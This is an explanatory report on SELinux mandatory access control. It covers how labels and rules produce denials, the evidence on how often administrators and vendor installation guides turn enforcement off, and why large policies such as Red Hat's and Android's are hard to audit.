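# Why Administrators Disable SELinux: Evidence on the Usability of Mandatory Access Control

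## How SELinux labels, decides and denies

Security-Enhanced Linux (SELinux) is part of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Every program goes through the kernel to open files, reach the network and start other programs. SELinux checks each of these requests against a central set of rules, called the policy, and blocks any request that no rule allows. Red Hat Enterprise Linux, a version of Linux that Red Hat sells for servers, installs with SELinux switched on and blocking. Administrators have long had a habit of switching it off, partly because of the way it works.

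Discretionary access control, the ordinary Linux scheme that predates SELinux, lets each file's owner decide who may read, write or execute it. *Where Do LSMs Fit?*, a primer from the AppArmor project, which develops an alternative to SELinux, describes the scheme's weaknesses. The owner can change the permissions at any time, and so can root, the administrator account, which also bypasses most of the checks. Programs that run under the same account have identical access, whatever their purpose. A web server can therefore read every file its account owns, including passwords in configuration files that have nothing to do with serving web pages.

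Under mandatory access control, a central policy determines access, and neither owners nor ordinary processes (running programs) can override it. The policy confines programs as well as people, so a program under an attacker's control cannot loosen its own limits. But somebody has to write and maintain that policy, which is difficult because, as AppArmor notes, a policy protects little if it is loose and breaks applications if it is tight.

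On Linux with SELinux, a request must pass both the ordinary permission check and the SELinux check. The kernel checks ordinary permissions first. If the request fails that check, the kernel never consults the SELinux rules and logs no SELinux denial, according to Red Hat's *Getting started with SELinux*.

### Labels and rules

SELinux attaches a label, also known as a security context, to every process and to every object a process might use, such as a file, a directory or a network port. A web server's label looks like this:

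`system_u:system_r:httpd_t:s0`

The four fields are the SELinux user, the role, the type and the security level. The policy maps each login account to an SELinux user, which is separate from the account. The role limits which types a process may take on. Files don't need a role, so they carry the placeholder `object_r`. Most rules use only the type. For historical reasons, a process's type is called its domain, so a specialist would say this web server runs "in the `httpd_t` domain".

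Files have types too. Web pages under `/var/www/html/` normally have the type `httpd_sys_content_t`, and temporary files under `/tmp` have `tmp_t`. The rules refer to these types rather than file names because one file can have several valid path names, as Red Hat points out.

An allow rule joins a domain to a type. The textbook *SELinux by Example* gives this one in its chapter *Concepts* (2006):

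`allow user_t bin_t : file { read execute getattr };`

The rule has four parts. The source, `user_t`, is the domain of the process making the request. The target, `bin_t`, is the type of the object. The object class, `file`, restricts the rule to ordinary files. The permissions in braces are the actions the rule allows. They are more specific than standard Linux's read, write and execute permissions. For instance, `getattr` covers looking up a file's date and permissions without opening it. Gentoo Wiki's *SELinux/Type enforcement* shows that files, symbolic links (pointers to other files) and directories each need a separate rule for reading because their classes differ, even if they have the same type.

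SELinux denies any access that no policy rule allows. This applies to root too, because SELinux has no built-in superuser. If root can do everything on a machine, it is because the policy allows it.

A new process keeps the domain of the process that started it unless the policy specifies a change. *Concepts* illustrates this with a user changing a password. Encrypted passwords are stored in a file of type `shadow_t`, which the password program may modify when it runs in the domain `passwd_t`. The user's command shell runs in `user_t`, which has no such access. The policy must therefore allow `user_t` to execute the program file, the program file to serve as an entry point to `passwd_t`, and `user_t` to transition to `passwd_t`. A further rule makes the transition automatic, so the user doesn't notice it. These rules are in addition to the one that lets the program edit the password file,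 and they serve a single command, whereas a whole system needs many thousands of permissions.

### One denial, step by step

Suppose a visitor requests a web page whose file is in a user's home directory. The web server runs in `httpd_t`, and the file has the type `user_home_t`, the usual type for personal files.

The server asks the kernel to read the file. The kernel looks at the ordinary permissions; the owner has made the file readable to everyone, so this check passes. SELinux then takes the two types from the two labels, adds the object class and the permission, and looks for a rule that covers the combination. It tries the access vector cache first, a store of earlier decisions that saves a search through the policy. The rule it needs would look like this:

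`allow httpd_t user_home_t : file read;`

No such rule is in force. A switch in the web server's policy, `httpd_enable_homedirs`, allows access to home directories, and ManKier's *httpd_selinux*, an online copy of the manual page, lists it as off by default. The kernel refuses the read and returns an error to the server.

In a demonstration in Red Hat's *Targeted Policy*, a web server first delivers a test file successfully. The administrator then changes the file's type to one meant for Samba, a file-sharing service, and leaves its ordinary permissions unchanged. The next request fails, and the visitor sees only "403 Forbidden". The web server's error log contains "Permission denied" but no reference to SELinux. The explanation is in the system's separate audit log.

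For the home-directory case the entry there would look roughly as follows (the line is modelled on one in Oracle's *Troubleshooting Access-Denial Messages*):

```
type=AVC msg=audit(1764939600.412:2071): avc:  denied  { read }
for  pid=4127 comm="httpd" name="index.html" dev="vda2" ino=40312
scontext=system_u:system_r:httpd_t:s0
tcontext=user_u:object_r:user_home_t:s0 tclass=file permissive=0
```

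Administrators call such a line an AVC message, after the access vector cache, or simply a denial.

| Field | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `type=AVC` | The record concerns an SELinux decision |
| `msg=audit(...)` | The time, in seconds since the start of 1970, and a serial number that ties together records of the same event |
| `denied { read }` | The decision and the permission the process lacked |
| `pid=4127`, `comm="httpd"` | The number of the process and the command that started it |
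| `name="index.html"` | The name of the file, here without its directory |
| `dev="vda2"`, `ino=40312` | The disk partition and the file's index number on it |
| `scontext=...` | The source context: the label of the process, with its domain `httpd_t` |
| `tcontext=...` | The target context: the label of the file, with its type `user_home_t` |
| `tclass=file` | The object class |
| `permissive=0` | SELinux was enforcing, so the kernel really did block the action |

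Red Hat's *SELinux denials in the Audit log* shows administrators how to turn such lines into sentences. This one means that SELinux stopped process 4127, a web server in the `httpd_t` domain, from reading an ordinary file of type `user_home_t`. The source type, target type, class and permission are the four parts of the missing rule, so a tool named audit2allow can write that rule from the log. Adding the rule may not be the right fix, because the file may have the wrong label or the administrator may have forgotten to set the switch.

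SELinux limits the damage an attacker can do after taking over a program. An intruder who controls the web server, for example, still cannot read home directories or the database's files, because no rule allows the server to access them. Without enforcement, only ordinary permissions restrict what that intruder can do to the rest of the machine.

### Targeted policies, strict policies and sensitivity labels

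How often users encounter denials depends on the policy. Red Hat's default is the targeted policy, which confines selected services and leaves most other programs unconfined. Red Hat's *Targeted Policy Overview*, written for Red Hat Enterprise Linux 5, lists twelve confined services, including the web server and two databases. The remote-login service was unconfined. Later versions confine almost every service that listens on a network, including remote login. By default, logged-in users' processes still run in `unconfined_t`, a domain with so many permissions that in practice the ordinary Linux checks decide what they can do. Red Hat's *Managing confined and unconfined users* confirms that this default extends to users with administrative privileges.

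Under a strict policy, every process and object has a specific domain or type, and the policy must provide for every interaction between them. Red Hat considered the strict policy much more complex than the targeted one and did not ship it with version 5. Under the targeted policy, someone installing a web application may encounter several denials in an afternoon, even if another person who edits documents on the same Linux machine never encounters any.

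The last field of the label, the sensitivity level, restricts where information can go. Type rules don't track this, because each rule covers only one pairing of a program with a kind of object. If one rule lets a program read a secret file and another lets it write to a public one, the program can copy the secret into the public file. Sensitivity levels prevent this by ranking data by secrecy and letting information move only to an equal or higher level.

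A security level consists of a ranked sensitivity *s* and a set *C* of unranked categories, such as projects or departments. *Concepts* defines (*s*₁, *C*₁) as dominating (*s*₂, *C*₂) if *s*₁ ≥ *s*₂ and *C*₁ contains every category in *C*₂. A process may read an object if the process's level dominates the object's. Two levels can be incomparable. For example, if one project's files are at `s2` with category `c1` and another's are at `s2` with `c2`, a process cleared for only one of the projects cannot read the other's files, although the sensitivity is the same.

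In the classic model, a process may write only to objects whose level dominates its own, which keeps secret information from flowing to lower levels. Red Hat's current version is stricter and by default lets a process write only at its own level. Red Hat's *Using Multi-Level Security (MLS)* describes sixteen sensitivities, from `s0` to `s15`. A user at `s2` can read files at `s0`, `s1` and `s2` but can modify only those at `s2`.

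A request must pass these checks as well as the type rules and the ordinary permissions. Both labels in the web server's denial end in `s0`, so the level did not cause it. Red Hat ships sensitivity labels of this kind in a separate policy, which omits the unconfined domains so that even root has limits. The company warns that this policy is complex and "does not map well to typical use cases", and that switching to it causes many denials on most systems, many of them hard to fix.

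### Permissive, disabled, and the way back

SELinux has three modes. In enforcing mode it blocks actions the policy does not allow and logs the denials. In permissive mode it makes the same checks and logs the denials but blocks nothing, and it still labels new files. In disabled mode it loads no policy, logs nothing and labels nothing.

A program can produce different log entries in permissive and enforcing modes. If it cannot read a directory, it may stop after a single denial in enforcing mode, but in permissive mode it continues into the directory and triggers further denials for the files inside, according to Red Hat's *Changing SELinux states and modes*. Permissive mode also records only the first of a series of identical denials.

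An administrator can make one domain permissive and leave the rest of the system enforcing. The command `semanage permissive -a httpd_t` does this for the web server. Before this feature existed, administrators sometimes made the whole machine permissive to investigate a single program, according to Red Hat's *Fixing Problems*. A log entry from a permissive domain still contains the word "denied" even though the action succeeded. The accompanying record of the system call (the program's request to the kernel) contains `success=yes` if the action went ahead.

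Root can make SELinux permissive across the whole machine at once by running `setenforce 0`. The change lasts until root runs `setenforce 1` or the machine restarts. Under the strict policy of 2006, root also had to be in a particular administrative domain to do this. Today's targeted policy leaves administrators unconfined by default, so they can stop enforcement with this one command, even though no ordinary process can override SELinux.

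Many people wrongly call this "disabling" SELinux, as *Remove support for SELinux runtime disable*, a 2020 proposal from the Fedora Linux project, notes. The confusion makes it hard to know what someone means by a "disabled" system in a forum post or survey. To disable SELinux properly, an administrator adds `selinux=0` to the kernel's startup settings and restarts. Older instructions, such as Red Hat's *Permanent Changes in SELinux States and Modes*, use the line `SELINUX=disabled` in a configuration file instead. On newer kernels, that line leaves SELinux present but without a policy, so SELinux applies no checks.

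Switching from permissive to enforcing mode is easy if the labels have stayed correct, but turning SELinux back on after disabling it requires the system to relabel the whole disk. Files created while SELinux is off have no labels, and the rules cannot work without them. Red Hat advises administrators to restart in permissive mode first. If they go straight to enforcing mode, the machine may fail to start because it needs some of the unlabelled files before the relabelling service has begun. Relabelling also discards corrections made with `chcon`, the command for temporary label changes.

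Relabelling time varies a great deal. Red Hat's support article *How to avoid long downtime at reboot due to relabelling* covers customers whose servers stay out of service while large file systems are relabelled. Fedora shortened the wait in version 37 by using all of a machine's processor cores, and Fedora's *SELinux Parallel Autorelabel* (2022) promised relabelling up to about 18 times faster. *Re: F37 proposal* (2022), a reply on Fedora's developer mailing list, reported smaller gains. A small four-core machine went from 6 minutes 40 seconds to 3 minutes 17 seconds, and a modern 16-core machine went from 3 minutes 17 seconds to 58 seconds.

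Large disks can still take far longer to relabel. In *Selinux full autorelabel on every upgrade*, a thread on the forum of openSUSE, another version of Linux, the owner of a storage server reported that it took 53 minutes. In *Full SELinux re-label after every DNF update*, on Fedora's forum, a user with a 12-core machine and a solid-state disk said that updates that used to take five minutes now took an hour. Software updates triggered the relabelling in both cases, rather than a return from disabled mode, but both involve the same pass over the file system. The Fedora user was asking for any alternative to disabling SELinux.

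## How often enforcement is switched off

The best-documented count of SELinux use, from February 2008, covers 347,347 machines, but most of them ran software that did not report whether SELinux was on. The later evidence is one more reading from the same survey, informal reports from administrators, and the defaults and installation guides of products that run on Linux.

### The Smolt survey

The 2008 count came from Smolt, a program that collected hardware data from users of Fedora, the Linux distribution that Red Hat sponsors. According to Byfield's *Smolt profiles distro hardware use*, Smolt ran in the setup wizard of a newly installed machine, and users had to opt in to send their data.

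Smolt began recording SELinux status with Fedora 8, and the totals appeared on its public statistics page in February 2008. James Morris, a kernel developer who worked on SELinux, posted them in *SELinux smolt stats*, a thread on Fedora's mailing lists (Morris, 2008). SELinux was enabled on 162,262 hosts (46.7%) and not enabled on 185,085 (53.3%). Morris asked what the numbers meant, and another subscriber, Valent Turkovic, thought they meant that more people disliked SELinux than liked it.

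Smolt's totals don't show how many machines had SELinux disabled. Walsh (2008), who worked on SELinux at Red Hat, called the figures "misleading" because Smolt recorded a machine as disabled whenever it had no data for it. The totals included earlier versions of Fedora, and other systems such as CentOS 5, that had never reported the setting. Two days later, Walsh added that half the machines had reported SELinux as enabled, but the other half had not necessarily reported it as disabled.

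Morris tried to correct for this by counting only the 136,719 hosts whose versions did report (130,282 on Fedora 8 and 6,437 on development versions), and suggested that the true share was "at least 74%", followed by a question mark. The figures in the post do not produce this estimate. Dividing the 162,262 enabled hosts by the reporting ones gives 119%. Dividing the reporting hosts by the disabled ones does give 74%, but that ratio does not measure how many people use SELinux.

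A better figure came a day later from a database query that Morris had requested. It covered only Fedora 8, where every host could report, and 94% of those hosts had SELinux enabled. Even this figure is not fully consistent with the published totals. It implies about 122,500 enabled hosts on Fedora 8, and the development versions could add at most 6,437, so roughly 33,000 of the enabled hosts must have come from versions that supposedly did not report. Morris admitted being unsure what the numbers meant.

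A month later the page had not changed. Smalley (2008), of the US National Security Agency, where SELinux originated, called the page "essentially useless in its current form" and asked for a version limited to Fedora 8 and later. Nemoy (2008), a Smolt developer, expected to have one some time after the release of Fedora 9.

Even an accurate count of machines with SELinux enabled would overstate enforcement, because it would include machines in permissive mode. When a subscriber asked whether Smolt's "Enabled=True" meant enforcing, Morris said it did not. The statistics page had a separate section on enforcement, but Smalley noticed that it mixed modes (such as permissive) with policy names (such as targeted and strict). Nemoy suspected that a database migration had confused the fields. The 94% is therefore an upper limit on the share of those Fedora 8 hosts that were enforcing.

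Kreuter (2008) warned in the same thread that Smolt's volunteers did not represent Fedora users in general, and the direction of the bias is hard to guess. People who refuse to send a hardware profile may care about security and keep SELinux on, or they may be experienced users who switch off whatever they don't need. A machine's first report also went out just after installation, before its owner had much chance to run into a denial. A developer named Mike explained in *smolt stale profiles* that machines that sent a profile during installation checked in again later, but the public page offered no way to exclude machines that had stopped checking in.

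People may disable SELinux for reasons other than dislike, so even an accurate count of disabled machines would not measure dislike, as Turkovic assumed it would. Kreuter pointed out that someone who had turned SELinux off under an earlier version of Fedora might leave it off to avoid relabelling a large disk. Another subscriber suggested that some owners had disabled it because of a particular application and would rather have kept it on.

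The later Smolt reading, from July 2010, was 68.9% enabled. Sundaram (2010) cited it in *Developers of packages please pay attention to selinux labeling*, while conceding that the statistics had gaps. Sundaram was replying to Pádraig Brady, who had written "Nobody I know enables SELinux" and had read Smolt's data as showing that about half of users left it on.

The figures of 94% and 68.9%, two years apart, do not establish a decline, because the first covers Fedora 8 alone and Sundaram did not specify which hosts the second covers. If Smolt was still recording machines without data as disabled, 68.9% is too low. Brady's impression could also be accurate even if the overall figure is high. Brady guessed that experienced users and developers were the ones who disabled SELinux, and a developer would mostly know such people.

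### Informal reports from administrators

People often run Fedora on their own desktops and laptops, so Smolt provides little information about the servers that companies depend on. Evidence about those servers is much more limited.

In *Feedback from Linux users about SELinux*, Ife (2009) reported a survey of colleagues at a company that hosted Linux systems for customers. The respondents had above-average technical experience with Linux and were generally open to security advice. Ife asked whether they would disable SELinux, make it permissive or leave it enforcing when installing Fedora, and why. Ife also asked them what SELinux was for and had them rate, from 0 to 5, how adequate ordinary Linux permissions were on desktops and on servers.

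Ife analyzed the responses but gave no counts. All the respondents thought of SELinux as a fine-grained form of access control, but none had any insight into the advantages and drawbacks of mandatory and discretionary schemes. The more they understood about SELinux, the more likely they were to enable it. Ife called the survey unscientific and the sample "way too small", and admitted to being biased by knowing everyone in it. It could also be that people who leave SELinux on understand it better because they have more occasion to learn about it.

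In 2012 someone asked on the mailing list of CentOS, a free rebuild of Red Hat Enterprise Linux, whether there were any statistics on SELinux in production. Peltier (2012) replied in *selinux on/off percentage*, describing the research computing group at Simon Fraser University in Canada. Almost all of the group's servers ran SELinux in enforcing mode, but one or perhaps two did not because they ran old code that would have taken months to figure out. The group did not turn SELinux on for desktops, and Peltier explained that managing it "in the context of research is very difficult".

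This is one manager's account of one university, but it describes a difference between servers and researchers' machines that an overall percentage would hide. A server usually runs the same few services for years, so an administrator can fix its denials once, while researchers keep installing and writing software that can cause new ones.

### Products that ship without enforcement

A vendor's default is stronger evidence than a few replies on a mailing list, because it applies to every new machine until someone changes it. Some Linux distributions now enforce SELinux policy by default, but products built on Linux often don't.

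Oracle shipped its Exadata database machines with SELinux disabled until 2025, when it made permissive mode the default on both database and storage servers. Oracle presents this change under the heading "Secure by Default", but in permissive mode SELinux only logs violations and does not block them. The new default came first in release 25.2 of the system software and, from August 2025, also applied to new installations of two older release lines.

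Existing customers may not even get the logging, because a machine updated to the new software keeps its previous SELinux mode. If SELinux was disabled, it stays disabled until an administrator changes the setting.

Other vendors have also chosen permissive mode. According to SUSE's *Understanding SELinux Basics*, version 16.0 of SUSE's server system for SAP business software is permissive if the SAP packages are installed. SUSE ships the ordinary edition of the same version in enforcing mode. Talos Linux, Sidero Labs' small operating system for running containers (packaged programs that share one kernel but are otherwise isolated), added SELinux in version 1.10. Sidero Labs made it permissive by default because some network and storage add-ons were incompatible. The company had tested enforcing mode only with the network add-on it ships.

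### What installation guides ask for

Even when an operating system enforces SELinux by default, the installation instructions for other software may include a step to turn enforcement off. Some of these instructions are for very widely used products. They show what the software's makers expect of a normal installation, though they don't prove that anyone followed them.

Kubernetes is the standard system for running containers across many machines. In Kubernetes' *Installing kubeadm*, the official guide to its setup tool, the instructions for Red Hat-style systems in version 1.36 (2026) include this step:

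`# Set SELinux in permissive mode (effectively disabling it)`

The commands in the Kubernetes installation guide switch the running machine to permissive mode and edit the configuration file so that the setting survives a restart. The guide explains that containers need access to the host's files, and that the step is necessary "until SELinux support is improved in the kubelet", the Kubernetes program that runs on each machine. It allows administrators to leave SELinux enabled if they know how to configure it, but warns that this may require settings the setup tool does not support.

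The guide originally gave only the temporary command, `setenforce 0`, so a restart could bring enforcement back and break the cluster. Georgiev fixed this in *install-kubeadm* by adding the permanent change. The resulting text, from the days of CentOS 7, already contained the promise of better support in the kubelet. Years later, both the promise and the permanent change remain. A machine set up this way would have counted as "enabled" in Smolt.

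NVIDIA's instructions for containers that use its graphics processors (GPUs) are narrower. On some Red Hat systems, such a container fails with the error "Insufficient Permissions". NVIDIA's *Troubleshooting* advises that users might have to start it with the option `--security-opt=label=disable`. The host keeps enforcing SELinux, but the container runs in an unconfined type and loses the separation that SELinux would otherwise provide. NVIDIA warns about this and recommends reviewing the machine's policies. The older *Installing on RHEL 7* has almost the same wording.

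For DGX, its own line of GPU computers, NVIDIA also has a way to give containers access to the GPUs without switching off their labels. NVIDIA's *Running Containers* describes a package with an SELinux policy, and the user starts the container with the type `nvidia_container_t`, which permits this access.

Guides for high-performance computing, in which many machines work together on scientific calculations, go further than Kubernetes. OpenHPC (2025), a Linux Foundation project that publishes recipes for building such clusters, calls SELinux "theoretically possible" on a cluster like the one it describes but does not cover it. It recommends disabling SELinux on the head node, the machine that manages the rest, because "even the use of permissive mode can be problematic". The recipe also turns off the head node's firewall and recommends protecting the cluster with a separate one. The installation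 guide for CraneSched, a job scheduler from Peking University, also has a "Disable SELinux" step, soon after one that stops the firewall.

Not everyone in scientific computing advises switching enforcement off. Open OnDemand is a web portal through which researchers use supercomputers, and its *Add SELinux* documents a policy package with separate switches for functions such as remote login and sending email. OpenHPC's recipe sets up the cluster with Warewulf, yet Warewulf's *Enterprise Linux Quickstart* contains a note for administrators whose newly installed machines are enforcing SELinux.

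Makers of hosting panels, the web interfaces through which hosting companies and their customers manage websites, use the firmest wording. cPanel's *Installation Guide* for Rocky Linux, another rebuild of Red Hat's system, contains the warning "To run cPanel & WHM on your server, SELinux must remain disabled." The wording was nearly identical in July 2020. cPanel works in permissive mode, but the company advises against it because of the number of log entries. The company has since dropped support for Rocky Linux, so the guide matters mainly for older servers. It still supports CloudLinux, but requires administrators to disable SELinux if they installed the operating system from a source other than WebPros, the company behind cPanel.

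*How to disable SELinux*, from the competing panel Webuzo, states that Webuzo "is not compatible with SELinux". If SELinux is on, the panel's interface displays a warning with a request to disable it. Administrators who know nothing about SELinux may first hear of it as a problem to fix.

Similar steps turn up in business software:

- Cloudera's *SELinux* covers a platform for storing and analysing large amounts of data. Cloudera supports permissive mode but recommends disabling SELinux on every machine until the cluster is up and running.
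- AppViewX's *Configuring SELinux* gives administrators a choice between permissive and disabled.
- Fortinet's *SELinux*, from a company that sells security products, describes a host on which the startup settings already disable SELinux. The guide then disables it a second time in the configuration file and calls this "good practice". Customers whose own standards require SELinux may enable it, at a possible cost in performance.

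These examples don't establish how often installation guides tell administrators to turn enforcement off, because nobody has drawn a representative sample of guides, and guides for software that works under enforcement may not mention SELinux at all. They do show that turning it off is often part of the official procedure. An administrator who follows the steps may turn it off without ever having seen a denial on that machine.

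### Figures from 2024 to 2026

Command Linux's *SELinux And AppArmor Adoption Statistics 2026* reports that 55.6% of enterprise Linux environments enforced SELinux or AppArmor in 2025. Because the figure combines the two, it would not give a rate for SELinux even if it were sound. The article credits it to "aggregated industry data" and, further down, to data from Command Linux itself and a firm called Market Growth Reports. No primary source with a sample or a method has been found.

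The article supports its figure with a Market Growth Reports study that measured something different, the share of organisations that had deployed SELinux, AppArmor or something similar within the previous twelve months. That share was more than 55%. An organisation could count with one enforcing server out of a thousand, or possibly with none if permissive machines qualify. The two percentages are close, but that does not confirm either of them.

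Other recent articles infer use from default settings. Linux Journal's *Securing Linux* (2025) reports growing use of both systems, largely on the grounds that more distributions now enable one of them by default. It does not measure how many machines keep that setting after installation.

The closest thing to a recent machine count is for AppArmor. The security company Qualys found that flaws in AppArmor affected more than 12.6 million enterprise Linux instances, according to ITPro's *Alert issued over critical vulnerabilities in Linux's AppArmor security layer* (2026). That figure counts systems exposed to the flaws and does not show how many were enforcing a policy.

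Red Hat's Insights service receives data from many customers' machines, but in 2024 even Red Hat found it hard to determine how many had SELinux enabled. Horky (2025), in *The SELinux problem that cast months-long shadow*, recounts how a faulty update that February caused an SELinux denial inside the program that collects this data. The program crashed on recent versions of Red Hat Enterprise Linux with SELinux enabled, and those machines stopped reporting. At emergency meetings, engineers asked how many customers and systems were affected and did not know how to find out. Horky's slides, which are a personal account and not a statement by Red Hat, give no total. Engineers have since gained access to usage trends. The incident also shows that counts based on such reports can be unreliable, because the machines temporarily missing from the data were the ones with SELinux on.

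The share of servers that currently enforce SELinux is therefore unknown, even for Red Hat's own system, as is the split of the rest between permissive and disabled modes. How many administrators switch enforcement off for an hour to investigate a fault, and how many never turn it back on, is also unknown. Counting modes would also miss partial exemptions, because a machine can be in enforcing mode while its web server runs in a permissive domain or its GPU containers run with their labels disabled.

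## How large SELinux policies are and why they are hard to read

One version of Red Hat's policy contains 262,796 allow rules. Each has the form described earlier, and an administrator can learn to read one in a few minutes. Reading them all at ten seconds each would take about 730 hours, or eighteen working weeks. The reader might still not know everything the policy permits, because rules can combine.

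### Where the size comes from

A policy has to settle what every domain may do to every type. Suppose there are *D* domains, *T* types and *n* object classes, and class *i* has *P*ᵢ permissions. The number of separate yes-or-no questions is then

*D* × *T* × (*P*₁ + *P*₂ + … + *P*ₙ)

When policy writers add a single type to a policy with 500 domains, they have to decide, for each permission, whether each of the 500 domains should have that permission on the new type. Most should not, and the writers add rules only for those that should.

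The figure of 262,796 comes from Red Hat's *Information Gathering Tools*, part of the guide to version 6 of its server system. The same count lists 3,001 types and 77 object classes. It doesn't separate domains from other types, so treating every type as a possible domain gives an upper limit:

3,001 × 3,001 × 77 = 693,462,077

There are about 690 million possible combinations of source, target and class. If each rule covers one combination, the written rules cover about one in 2,600. The true share must be higher, because many types belong only to files, ports and other objects that never make requests and so cannot be sources. If one type in ten were a domain (a type given to processes), there would be about 69 million combinations, and the rules would cover roughly 0.4% of them.

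These counts are old and probably describe only version 6, because Red Hat printed identical ones in the guide to version 7 under a newer policy format number. In version 4, the compiled policy, which is the form the kernel loads, had 316 types and 11,134 allow rules. From version 4 to version 6, the number of types grew 9.5-fold, the number of allow rules 24-fold, and the number of possible pairs of types about 90-fold. Part of the increase is probably because Red Hat confined more services over time.

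Policies also grow when kernel developers add new kinds of object or new permissions, because policy writers then have to update the policy to cover them. bcotton's *F34 Change*, a proposal that Fedora accepted for version 34, is an example of such an update.

### Six years of Android's policy

Android has its own version of SELinux and keeps it enforcing on nearly all devices. Google publishes the policy and its change history since 2012. *An Historical Analysis of the SEAndroid Policy Evolution* (Im, Chen and Wallach, 2018) uses this history to measure how the policy grew.

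Counting rules would have misled them, because one rule can grant a single permission or tens of thousands. They instead broke the rules down into units they called boxes, each made up of one source type, one target type, one class and one permission. The textbook rule quoted earlier, which lets `user_t` read, execute and look up files of type `bin_t`, fills three boxes. Their program expanded all the shorthand in the policy, listed every box the allow rules filled, and subtracted any that a "neverallow" rule covered. A neverallow rule is a safeguard for policy authors that makes the policy fail to compile if an allow rule conflicts with it.

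They ran this analysis on 16,100 changes made between January 2012 and August 2018. Rules and boxes both grew roughly exponentially, except between mid-2013 and mid-2015. During that period a Google engineer placed all types in a single unconfined domain to stop the basic policy from causing denials, intending to tighten it later. The number of rules fell from 1,000 to 200, but the policy became more than ten times as permissive, with the number of boxes rising from 214,000 to 2,315,000. Google then spent about a year and a half removing the unconfined domain, which was out of use by Android 6.0.

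By July 2017 the Android policy had 91 classes and 1,603 permissions. Red Hat counts only 229 permissions for 77 classes, probably because it counts a name such as `read` once, even when several classes share it. If the Android figure counts each class's permissions separately, there are 1,603 permissions to allow or deny for each pairing of a domain with a type.

Im and colleagues extended their fitted curves and estimated that types and rules might double between mid-2018 and mid-2020. They called the growth in boxes "super-exponential" because fitting it took three successive curves, each steeper than the last. The evidence for acceleration is weaker than the evidence for growth. The number of boxes jumps when Google releases a version with many new types, and a few large jumps can steepen a curve. They also found that the average number of boxes per rule was fairly stable from Android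 6.0 to 9.0, which is hard to reconcile with boxes steadily outgrowing rules.

Later work doesn't settle whether the doubling happened. *SEPAL* (Yu, Yang et al., 2021) counted 27,668 allow rules across Google's policies for Android 5 to 9, or about 5,500 per version, but the earlier study also stopped at Android 9. For Android 11, *Automated SELinux RBAC Policy Verification Using SMT* (Pahuja, Tang and Tsoutsman, 2023) reported more than 200 policy files of around 100 to 200 lines each. That is roughly 20,000 to 40,000 lines, but a line count can't be compared directly with a rule count.

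Phone manufacturers add their own rules. Yu and colleagues extracted 595,236 of them from 774 copies of Android that 72 manufacturers shipped, an average of about 770 per copy.

A mandatory policy can be much smaller. Tizen, another Linux-based system for mobile devices, uses a simpler label scheme called Smack. Im and colleagues counted 2,134 rules in both Tizen 3.0 and 4.0, despite large changes to the rest of the system. Tizen's developers had redesigned the policy to provide only minimal separation and moved individual apps' permissions to a separate program. Im and colleagues did not say which system was safer, and noted that Tizen's short policy could be an oversimplification.

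### What the shorthand hides

Policy authors rarely write out every rule in full. They use attributes, which name groups of types, to apply one rule to a whole group. They also use macros, which are names that the build tools replace with policy text. In Android's policy, for example, the macro `rw_file_perms` stands for eight permissions, including `open`, `read` and `write`.

Attributes reduce the number of rules a policy's writers need. *Tools for Manipulating and Analyzing SELinux*, CentOS's copy of Red Hat's guide, lists 2,292 allow rules and 81 attributes in the source policy for Red Hat Enterprise Linux 4. The compiled version has no attributes and 11,134 allow rules, almost five times as many.

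The authors have less to write, but a reader who wants to know what a rule permits has to look up every name in it. Android 9 contains this rule:

`allow domain fs_type:dir getattr;`

The rule applies widely because `domain` is an attribute that includes virtually every process and `fs_type` is one that covers directories across the system, yet it looks no more important than any other rule. It is one of five rules that together fill more than 110,000 boxes. To withdraw this permission from a few programs, Google would have to split the rule or carve out exceptions.

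Because groups overlap, several rules can grant the same permission. Im and colleagues found 23 separate rules that let Android's main system process search system directories. Many of these rules don't mention the process and affect it only through attributes and macros, some of which expand into further macros. An engineer would have to tighten all 23 rules to remove the permission.

The meaning of an attribute can also differ between devices. Yu and colleagues describe `hal_audio`, a group meant for audio services. Some manufacturers added infrared services to it, so every rule written for `hal_audio` also applied to those services, even though the text of the rules was the same as in Google's version. On a Huawei P20 phone, the researchers checked by hand 368 permissions that their software had flagged as suspicious. They judged 283 unnecessary and too permissive, and attributed nearly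 half of the problem to `hal_audio`.

Policy developers sometimes need to expand macros into the underlying allow rules, and the source package for CentOS's policy includes a tool that does this. A fully expanded policy is more explicit but harder to follow in other ways, because it is much longer and omits the neverallow rules, which show what the developers meant to prevent.

In *Policy Description Language for Authorization Using Logic-Based Programming*, Hashimoto, Tsuii and colleagues (2026) tried to design a language that would make SELinux policies shorter. Their paper is an English translation of an article from September 2010. They rewrote a policy of 6,524 lines in 335 lines, a 95% reduction. But the printed listing shrank only from 133 pages to 95, because each new line contained long conditions. They conceded that individual rules had become harder to read, although the overall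 structure was clearer.

### How harmless rules combine

Hashimoto and colleagues also counted nearly 40,000 lines of rules in the simplified policy that individual users received by default. This figure dates from 2010 or earlier, although the translation is more recent. They argued that a person can understand each line and still find it difficult to judge what the lines do together.

One reason is that access can pass from one program to another. Suppose a company's website lets staff order overnight reports. The web server writes each order to a job file, and a scheduler later reads the file and runs the commands in it. The policy needs two rules for this (the scheduler's type names are made up, and a real policy would need a few more permissions, such as `open`):

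```
allow httpd_t job_file_t : file write;
allow scheduler_t job_file_t : file read;
```

Both rules are reasonable. The scheduler also runs personal jobs for the staff, so the policy lets it change and delete files in their home directories. The web server has no access to home directories, but an intruder who takes it over can write a job that deletes everyone's files, and the scheduler will run it. SELinux checks each step, finds a rule that allows it, and logs no denial.

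A search of this policy for rules connecting `httpd_t` with `user_home_t` would find none. A neverallow rule against that access would not help either, because no allow rule conflicts with it. To find the path, a reviewer has to list everything the web server can write, then every program that reads any of it, then everything those programs can do. With 3,001 types, there are about 9 million ordered pairs and 27 billion ordered triples to consider. Software can trace such chains, but a person still has to specify which ones are unwanted. Pahuja and colleagues' tool, for instance, reports a problem only when the policy contradicts a requirement its user has supplied.

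Yu and colleagues describe an exploitable flaw in a storage driver on phones with MediaTek chips. The original policy let only one system service reach the driver, but several devices came with two additional rules that opened another route. A malicious program could contact the process that handles the phone's radio, through it reach a service named `em_svr`, and use that service to reach the driver.

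Google's own policy has had a similar problem. In Android 11, two rules let preinstalled system apps write to files in a directory used for app updates and read the related logs. Pahuja and colleagues explain that an attacker could have used a system app to put a malicious app in that directory, from which Android installed updates automatically. This example is less clear-cut than the MediaTek one because the write permission was too broad by itself. But to a reviewer who didn't know how Android used the directory, the rule granting that permission would have looked like any other rule about files.

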